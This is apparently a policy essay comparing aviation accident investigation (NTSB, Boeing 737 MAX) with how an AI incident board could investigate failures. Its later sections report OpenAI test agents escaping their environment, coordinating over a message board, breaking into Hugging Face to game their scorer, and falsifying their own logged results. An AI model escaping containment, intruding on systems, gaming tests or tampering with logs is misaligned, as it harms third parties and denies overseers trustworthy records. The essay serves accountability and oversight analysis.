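Many of those people have worked in the industry or hope to. The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI developers. Article 92 also lets the Commission bring in outside experts for a single evaluation, so it doesn't need to employ a specialist in every danger. EU officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that creates a conflict of interest. In the United States, federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. An official who used to work for a developer and still held its shares would normally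 have to sell them or stay out of its case. Like the rules for outside evaluators, these rules are less effective against conflicts that come from friendships than against financial ones.

A small staff also has to rely on developers' own tests. In 2001 the FDA had Merck's report on deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, but not the internal analysis that showed a higher risk. A regulator with Article 91's powers could have asked for every analysis of those deaths and fined the company for an incomplete or misleading answer, but it would still have needed some reason to ask. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, 高 reported.

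Whistleblowers can supply that reason. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and one engineer's message that a safeguard test exists could be more useful than another 100 pages of general documentation. The Office can also compare companies by, for example, asking 30 developers the same question about self-harm filters and seeing which one has fallen behind the others. A claimant who has only one defendant's files cannot make that comparison.

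The answers will be hard to compare if each developer has chosen its own test conversations. The Commission could solve this by using Article 92 to run the same set of conversations on every model. It would have to keep them secret, as a court's expert would, and replace them regularly. All of that also takes staff. It would cost less to have the developer's employees do some of the checking on the regulator's behalf, as aircraft manufacturers' employees have long done in the United States.

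## What does aviation show about investigating with the manufacturer's help?

American aviation relies on manufacturers' employees at two stages. Before a new aircraft enters service, they check much of its design on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a crash, they help investigators find out what went wrong. This help has worked fairly well because a public agency controls the evidence and parties with different interests watch each other. The design checks failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

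### Who controls the evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. According to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, it is independent of the rest of the government and led by five members, no more than three of them from one political party. Its independence lets it criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as freely as it criticises a manufacturer. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

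Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, take charge of the wreckage and inspect a company's records. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it alone decides how to test a part, who will test it and who may watch. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, sets a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly concealing or withholding part of a crashed aircraft, but this offense does not cover withholding a study in the manufacturer's files that raises safety concerns.

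The most useful evidence often comes from two recorders, one for conversation and sounds in the cockpit and the other for flight data. American rules require the flight data recorder on modern airliners to keep 88 kinds of measurement for at least 25 hours, so the manufacturer cannot decide after a crash what the aircraft should have recorded.

The NTSB is too small to do all the technical work itself. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* reported that the agency's aviation office had about 120 people for more than 1,200 events a year. Under its *party system*, the NTSB therefore invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to supply specialists. The NTSB's *The Party System* says that the FAA is automatically a party, but the NTSB chooses the others.

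In a major investigation, NTSB staff lead groups on subjects such as engines, structures and the crew's performance. A Boeing engineer might examine a rudder valve alongside an airline mechanic. Each group writes a factual report, which the NTSB eventually publishes. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without the parties, although each party can submit its own analysis. The board members vote on the probable cause, normally at a public meeting.

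The rules reproduced by FindLaw do not let a party be represented by lawyers or by anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The NTSB can also show one party's confidential information to another, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to mislead an airline that knows the same aircraft. Representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but it also states that the facts they learn may eventually be used in court.

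Taking part in the investigation gives manufacturers an advantage. Their engineers may see the wreckage months before a claimant's expert does. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* points out that pilots and their families rarely get access to the evidence until the investigation ends. If the same system applied to the chatbot case, the developer's engineers could help examine the failed model while the injured user waited for the report.

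### RAND's study of the party system

In the late 1990s the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned the research organisation RAND to examine whether the agency could still investigate major accidents properly. RAND's methods included a survey of NTSB staff. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) gives some early results. Employees worked an average of 52 hours a week, compared with 42 in the industry, and 40 per cent of the most experienced said they were receiving no training. A survey is good evidence of overwork, but it is less useful for measuring how often companies withhold evidence, because investigators cannot report documents they never learned about.

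Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances but has inherent conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or public trust in it. A manufacturer may later have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars because of facts it helped establish.

The investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer for evidence. Investigators suspected that air-conditioning equipment had heated vapour in the centre fuel tank. Boeing told the NTSB it had no studies that would support or disprove the theory. It had one, about the military version of the 747, but took three years to acknowledge and release it, according to Salon. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civilian and military divisions. Even if that was true, the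 NTSB had depended on Boeing to know what was in its own files.

Defenders of the system reply that the parties' conflicts of interest offset each other. An airline wants to show that the aircraft was faulty, the manufacturer wants to show that the airline maintained it badly, and each can expose the other's mistakes. Hall also pointed out that Boeing had found a flaw in the 737's rudder through its own tests and told investigators, although the redesign cost well over $100 million.

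But the parties' interests do not always conflict. During an earlier investigation of a 737 crash, Boeing and United Airlines found another 737 with rudder problems and did not tell the NTSB until they had a chance to test it. When their interests do conflict, the parties may try to influence the conclusions. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001, the NTSB's chairman at the time said that both the airline and Airbus had put intense pressure on board members. The board then reordered the causes its staff had listed, putting more emphasis on the rudder's design and less on pilot training. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the new order could be justified because it matched the board's latest recommendations, but that it could also look like a response to lobbying.

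RAND proposed keeping the parties while reducing the NTSB's dependence on them. It wanted the NTSB to train its staff better and to include independent consultants and academics as full members of investigations. It also suggested letting claimants ask the board to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit uncovers new evidence. By 2007 the NTSB had an agreement with NASA, but outside experts still mostly played a supporting role, according to the Congressional Research Service.

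Lebow opposed admitting claimants as parties. She said that families lack technical expertise, which is a weak objection because they could send an engineer, as Boeing does. Her fear that lawyers would rush to sign up clients is more serious, because lawyers competing for clients at a crash site could delay urgent work. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent engineer chosen by the families watch any test that destroys evidence, without joining the rest of the investigation.

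### Why juries do not see the board's conclusions

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. The rule dates back at least to a 1958 aviation law, before the NTSB existed. One reason for it is that jurors might simply adopt the board's answer. Even a lawyer for victims' families told Salon, "If you get the cop you get the verdict." The board also uses evidence that neither side has tested by cross-examination, and it gets help from the likely defendant but not from the claimants.

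According to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, courts generally do not apply the ban to individual investigators' factual reports, and either side may argue for a cause other than the one the board found. A claimant could therefore use an investigator's measurements of a broken valve, but not the board's conclusion that the valve caused the crash.

Whether a court accepts a fact can depend on which document it comes from. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, even though the expert had cited it only for facts. Mondaq's *Federal court strikes NTSB report and expert opinion that relied on it* explains that the judge applied the statute on NTSB reports literally. The expert would have been safer citing the investigators' separate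 factual reports.

Cockpit voice recordings get extra protection. A judge can order disclosure of a recording if the published transcript does not give a party enough information for a fair trial, but must restrict the recording's use to the lawsuit. The protective order in the New York Times case similarly restricts the use of ChatGPT conversations.

The ban on using the board's conclusions probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but they still have a reason to influence the result. A finding against a manufacturer can damage its sales and weaken its position in settlement talks.

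### One sensor and a few seconds

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a vane that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

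The first version of MCAS was less dangerous because it activated only if a second type of sensor also detected an unusual manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the second condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, one faulty vane could force the nose down. If the pilots corrected it with the switches on their controls, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

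Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure. Aviation standards allow such failures up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about once in a billion. The lower classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. Suppose the failure happened as often as the standard allowed, and crews failed to recover with probability *q*. To keep crashes below one in a billion hours,

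$$10^{-5}\times q \leq 10^{-9}$$

so no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. If one in 100 failed, crashes would be 100 times as frequent as the standard allowed. The safety of the design therefore rested on an assumption about people under stress.

Boeing had tested that assumption poorly. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in simulator tests without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause the movement. On a real flight, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so pilots had to find the important problem among several alarms. Developers make a similar mistake when they test a chatbot's safeguards only on single prompts.

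### What the regulator did not know

The Boeing employees who checked the MAX for the FAA stayed on Boeing's payroll. This kind of delegation works only if those employees can report bad news and the regulator keeps control of the riskiest decisions.

In its final report of September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that neither condition held. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

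Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2016 its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become.

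Different Boeing employees had told other FAA officials that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, as prosecutors acknowledged in their 2021 agreement with the company. Telling a regulator is therefore not enough if the information never reaches the person making the decision. An AI developer could tell a cybersecurity official that a safeguard had failed while the official responsible for children's safety remained unaware.

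### What each inquiry found

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Under international rules, Indonesia led the first investigation and Ethiopia led the second. The NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was designed, with Boeing and the FAA as technical advisers.

Indonesian investigators found that a replacement vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated it. The flight recorder showed that the pilots had countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, when a different crew survived after turning off power to the stabiliser. The final report listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's design, maintenance and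 the crew's coordination.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the MCAS software. It still let the aircraft keep flying, with a reminder to pilots of the emergency procedure. On Flight 302, the pilots followed part of that procedure by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

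Investigators still disagreed about parts of the Flight 302 crash after they had the recorders' data. Ethiopian investigators blamed the faulty vane reading on electrical defects from production. The NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the vane, and said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. French investigators also wanted more analysis of the crew. None disputed that MCAS had responded to a false reading, which is the most important fact for judging the design.

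In October 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported on a wider technical review of how the design had won approval. They found that Boeing's documents had described MCAS in fragments and had not assessed it as a complete system, and that the FAA was not involved enough to judge the work independently. Flight recorders could not have revealed these problems in the approval process.

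The House committee then obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including the 2012 test result. It also found that Boeing had known since 2017 that a warning about conflicting readings from the two vanes did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing had planned to fix the warning in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or its customers about the problem until after the first crash.

Prosecutors focused on whether Boeing had deceived the government. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of those pilots, the only person prosecutors charged. After a dispute over whether Boeing had kept the agreement, prosecutors and the company made a new one. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025 at the government's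 request, so Boeing itself never faced a criminal trial.

Each inquiry depended on the powers of the people running it. The crash investigators could reconstruct the flights without Boeing's internal emails, but Congress needed company records to learn about a test Boeing had never reported. A claimant might need both kinds of evidence to prove negligence, because a design can be faulty even if its manufacturer had no good reason to expect the fault.

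### What the civil juries decided

In November 2021 Boeing accepted sole responsibility for compensating the families still suing in Chicago over the Ethiopian crash. It conceded that an unsafe condition in the aircraft had helped cause the crash. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages. The juries therefore decided only how much each family should receive.

By August 2026 juries had returned three verdicts, according to La Télé's *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026):

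| Trial | Award | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | $28.45 million | Widower of one victim |
| May 2026 | $49.5 million | Family of Samya Stumo, 24 |
| August 2026 | $29 million | Family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer |

The aircraft's design was the same in every case, so the difference between $28.45 million and $49.5 million is not evidence about the design. Boeing has settled almost all the other lawsuits on confidential terms. *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker* (Corry, 2026) reports that Ryan's case was one of the last and that his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had rejected settlement offers to seek accountability at trial. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at the trial she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

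Boeing's admission of liability helped the families, who no longer had to prove how MCAS had caused the crash. It also spared Boeing a trial about what its managers knew. An AI developer with damaging test records could also admit liability, and the public would then learn much less than it did from *Benavides*, in which Tesla contested liability and the jury saw recovered crash data.

Boeing's shareholders took a different route, a Delaware lawsuit alleging that the company's directors had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. They relied on internal records that the law entitled them to inspect. A judge let the main claim proceed in September 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The case could expose failures by the board, but it did not require a ruling on whether MCAS was a reasonable design.

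### Which of aviation's advantages does AI have?

The table compares the evidence available after an airline crash with what an investigator could expect after a chatbot injury.

| What aviation investigators need | What they usually have | What exists for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records of the event | Recorders that the law requires | Logs whose contents and lifespan depend largely on the developer |
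| The failed product | Wreckage under the NTSB's control | Weights, filters and settings, if the developer kept them |
| Engineering standards | Failure categories and maximum rates | Many tests, but no agreed limit on dangerous replies |
| Outside experts | Airlines, pilots, NASA and foreign authorities | A few evaluators and academics with limited access |

Chatbot conversations are easier to record than cockpit conversations, because a developer can store the exact text cheaply and investigators do not have to reconstruct the words from sounds in a damaged cockpit. But American law does not generally require developers to keep these logs or their old models. To be useful, the logs would also have to include which filters were running and what score they gave each message.

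Even a compulsory recorder can fail to preserve evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the cabin of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the accident.

The Alaska Airlines case also shows how physical evidence can make up for missing records. Boeing could not produce a record of workers removing and refitting the panel, but investigators found no marks around the holes where four bolts should have held it, and concluded that the bolts had been missing before the flight. Deleted model weights leave no comparable physical evidence, but if a developer keeps the complete system, investigators can rerun the failure, which is impossible with wreckage.

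Everyone reviewing MCAS shared the same categories of failure, so they could identify Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots. Chatbot developers still have no settled way to count failures. Copying aviation's numerical limits would not solve this. The MAX met its paperwork requirements because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category, and a chatbot could similarly pass a strict limit if its developer tested it on unrealistic conversations.

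An airline flies and repairs the manufacturer's aircraft every day, so its staff can challenge the manufacturer's engineers from experience. AI has experts outside any one developer, but few of them know the particular model that failed. The closest equivalent to the airline may be a business that runs its own service on a developer's model. It has its own logs, its engineers know how the model behaves with real users, and after an injury it has a strong financial reason to show that the developer was at fault.

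## What could an AI incident board find out?

An AI incident board would investigate serious failures of AI systems much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The United States does not have one yet, but a bipartisan bill from November 2026 would create one. The best guide to what such a board could find out is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Outside researchers worked out in detail what the agents did, but they learned much less about why OpenAI had not stopped the agents sooner, which matters more for judging whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

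### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

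The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
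| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know where they had been. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen passwords and keys in the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. The companies were cooperating, but if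 they had been suing each other, a board with power over both might have been needed to combine the evidence.

OpenAI strengthened its test security after July, but not enough to prevent another escape in September, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A board could have checked the repairs before testing resumed, or at least told the public whether OpenAI had finished them.

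### What outsiders could check

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked on seven agreed questions, covering dates that OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from research.

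OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the researchers compared the transcripts with a separate record, the message board the agents had used. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

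Any investigator with two records of the same events can use this check. The researchers got the missing transcripts because OpenAI chose to invite them back, but a board could demand such transcripts. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, found the original limits surprising but credited OpenAI for the return visits.

The extra access changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they had mainly been looking for clues about how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. They could already generate the code that proved a task was complete, but a published paper about the test had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the code improperly. OpenAI was not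 running any such check. A developer that accepted the first explanation might only move the solutions somewhere safer, which would leave agents with the same reason to attack whatever they thought was grading them.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different logs, and a board could find out by questioning the engineers who built the logs.

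Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign of this. Hugging Face avoided that risk by using open models for its own reconstruction. An investigator can also run open models without sending confidential transcripts to another developer.

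The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's response. We therefore have only OpenAI's own account of what happened on 27 June. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise at the time that agents were using a message board, or why that mattered. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A board would want to know what the team that noticed the problem in May had told those leaders. It would also need to judge the decision to continue by what staff could see that day, before anyone knew about Hugging Face.

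### The suit against five developers

In November 2026 the advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped, broke into another company's platform and went undetected for days. OpenAI's own report confirms these basic facts.

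The complaint cites press reports for other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that the five companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. No court has ruled on those allegations. The July incident is good evidence that OpenAI failed to contain one set of tests, but it is weak evidence of how well Google or Meta contains theirs.

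California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private claimant seek an injunction but not damages, and requires the claimant to have lost money or property. Under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an organisation can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to counter the conduct it is challenging. If the groups meet it, they could use discovery to ask about the subjects that METR's agreement excluded. But they would be asking as opponents, and a judge could refuse requests that went beyond their claims. A board could investigate a failure without first having to show that anyone had broken the law.

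### The record an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the evidence needed to analyze an incident into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools an agent used. The table shows how more specific records would help with the July incident.

| Record | What it could help settle |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the prototype was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol |
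| Instructions | Which methods OpenAI had told the agents not to use |
| Tool actions, with times | Which agent did what, and in what order |
| Messages and stored memory | How a discovery by one agent reached hundreds of others |
| Monitoring alerts and staff replies | What OpenAI could have known on 27 June and 5 July |
| Earlier test and training results | Whether similar behaviour had already appeared |
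| Decisions to release, continue or restart | Who allowed testing to resume on 7 July, and on what evidence |

Some of this was missing in July. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI also replaced the internal service on 6 July, which erased the messages that agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so a board could have asked to examine it.

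*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an agent's whole path to an incident, because misleading material that influenced the agent may be gone by the time anyone investigates. It also recommends recording changes to an agent's memory in a way that resists tampering, and the falsified results show why this is needed. Unlike an aircraft, which can't rewrite its flight recorder, an agent with enough access may be able to alter its logs, so the developer should keep a copy that no agent can reach.

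### Replaying an incident

Once investigators suspect a cause, they can run the model again with that cause removed. *Why did my model do that* describes several investigations of this kind and calls careful changes to the prompt or surroundings "by far our most effective method" for testing an explanation.

One suspected cause of the July attack was that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

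$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause. Agents may have worked longer on the impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that longer runs made agents more likely to join the board. A replay could separate the two explanations by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same time limit.

Suppose investigators run 1,000 agents on impossible tasks and 1,000 on solvable ones. 120 agents leave the test environment when the task is impossible, and 30 do when it is solvable. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points if every agent acts independently.

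The agents in July did not act independently, because once one of them found a way in, it told the others. If *n* agents work in groups of *m*, they provide only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents, where *ρ* measures how alike the members of a group behave, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identically). With groups of 100 and a *ρ* of 0.5, 1,000 agents count as only about 20. The margin of error grows to roughly 16 points, and the 9-point difference could easily be chance. Smaller groups would give a more precise answer but would be less like July, when more than a thousand agents shared a board. A convincing replay would need many large groups, some running for days.

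Even then, replays would show only what tends to happen, because a model's output is partly random. If 12 per cent of agents leave in the replays, the setup was dangerous, but nobody can say whether a particular agent would have stayed if its task had been solvable. Investigators can get closer to answering that by restarting from a saved moment, such as just before an agent read its first message from another, and changing only that message.

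Investigators would also have to use a copy of Hugging Face, because nobody can let agents attack the real one again, and a model that recognises the copy might behave differently. It can also be hard to know what an experiment has changed. For example, if investigators tell agents that a task may be impossible, they also hint that giving up is acceptable.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers get. If that is right, OpenAI already had a much safer way to run agents, which is useful evidence of a reasonable alternative. OpenAI can reply that a test of maximum ability has to remove some safeguards, but that does not explain why this test had to remove all the safeguards it did. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions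 together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. The report also names ChatGPT's setup in one passage and that of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another. METR could not repeat the experiment on the prototype, but a board could order OpenAI to restore the encrypted copy and run it under supervision.

Replaying a finished model can't show how it came to behave as it does. OpenAI's review found that unauthorised probing increased during one of the prototype's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. To test properly whether those rewards caused the increase, investigators would have to retrain the model without them.

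### The review board bill and its predecessor

DiMolfetta (2026) reported the proposal on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so this one must pass before then. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and that Democrats will control both chambers and have the power to subpoena. A congressional committee could therefore investigate the events of July before any board exists.

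The nearest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up under a 2021 order from President Biden. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

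The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later found no evidence for a central part of that explanation and told the board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, in response to the board's repeated questions. The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know either, and a subpoena could not have produced logs that no longer existed.

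Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, since the government was both a victim and a major customer, but other companies might refuse. The board's dependence on the executive branch was also a weakness. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

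The new bill's value will depend largely on the terms below. The right-hand column gives the ones that the July incident supports.

| Term | Cyber Safety Review Board | A board able to investigate July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Officials and private experts, mostly with other jobs | Full-time investigators, including AI specialists with no developer ties |
| Trigger | Some major incidents, or a request from the president or homeland security secretary | Serious incidents and near misses, with the board free to choose its own cases |
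| Evidence | Voluntary | Subpoenas for records, staff and working copies of models |
| Confidentiality | Protection for sensitive business information | Protection for weights, attack methods and interviews |
| Publication | Reports went to the president through the secretary | A public report by a deadline, with the board deciding on redactions |
| Use in court | No special statutory bar | Facts admissible, conclusions excluded |

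### Candour and the victims' need for evidence

Without a special rule, a jury might hear all of the board's conclusions. Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets civil courts admit factual findings from an authorised official investigation unless they appear untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), a case about a Navy training crash, the US Supreme Court held that such findings can include the investigator's opinions. Congress made a special rule for the NTSB that bars juries from seeing its conclusions.

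A company that expects its answers to become evidence will probably let its lawyers write them, and the most valuable disclosures might be the first they leave out. On 6 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service, but had no reason to think they had hurt anyone outside the company. State laws mostly require notice of more serious incidents than this. If OpenAI could have reported the takeover confidentially, a board might have questioned the decision to resume testing the next day and warned other developers.

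Voluntary investigations implicitly make a similar trade. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. A board with subpoena power would have less need to keep companies happy. But a subpoena can't make a frightened engineer remember what someone said on a call, so some protection for witnesses is still worthwhile.

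The best compromise is to protect what people tell the board but not the records that already existed. An engineer's interview about 27 June would stay out of court, while the alert and the messages sent that day would remain open to discovery. Companies also should not be able to withhold those records by involving their lawyers. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its counsel. In litigation over a 2019 breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that the bank's lawyers had commissioned from a security firm, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

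An ordinary person whose account the agents had used might not have the skilled staff, logs and help from OpenAI that Hugging Face had. OpenAI said in July that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services in connection with the attack. A board could tell each victim what had happened to their data without waiting for the final report, and tell them which records to request if they wanted to sue.

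### Developers' specialists on the board

Nobody understood the July records better than OpenAI's staff. METR's team questioned nine OpenAI researchers and needed one of them to help examine 18.8 million entries outside the main dataset. A board that excluded such people would work slowly and make avoidable mistakes. But these staff might also be defending their own decisions, their employer and the value of their shares.

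The board should let the developer's employees explain systems, retrieve records and correct factual errors, while its own staff choose the questions and write the conclusions. Specialists from rival developers are not an easy substitute, because they could learn commercial secrets and might prefer a lenient verdict if their own agents had misbehaved in similar ways. The Cyber Safety Review Board faced one such conflict in its Microsoft review, and an acting deputy chair replaced Heather Adkins, a Google executive, for that review.

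Hugging Face's engineers would be better placed to challenge OpenAI's reading of the logs. The company had its own record of the attack and an interest in showing that OpenAI was at fault, as an airline does when it disputes a manufacturer's account. But its engineers too would have a reason to play down weaknesses in their own security. Many people injured by chatbots lack comparable evidence and expertise, and in those cases the board would need to pay an independent specialist to question the developer's evidence on the injured person's behalf.
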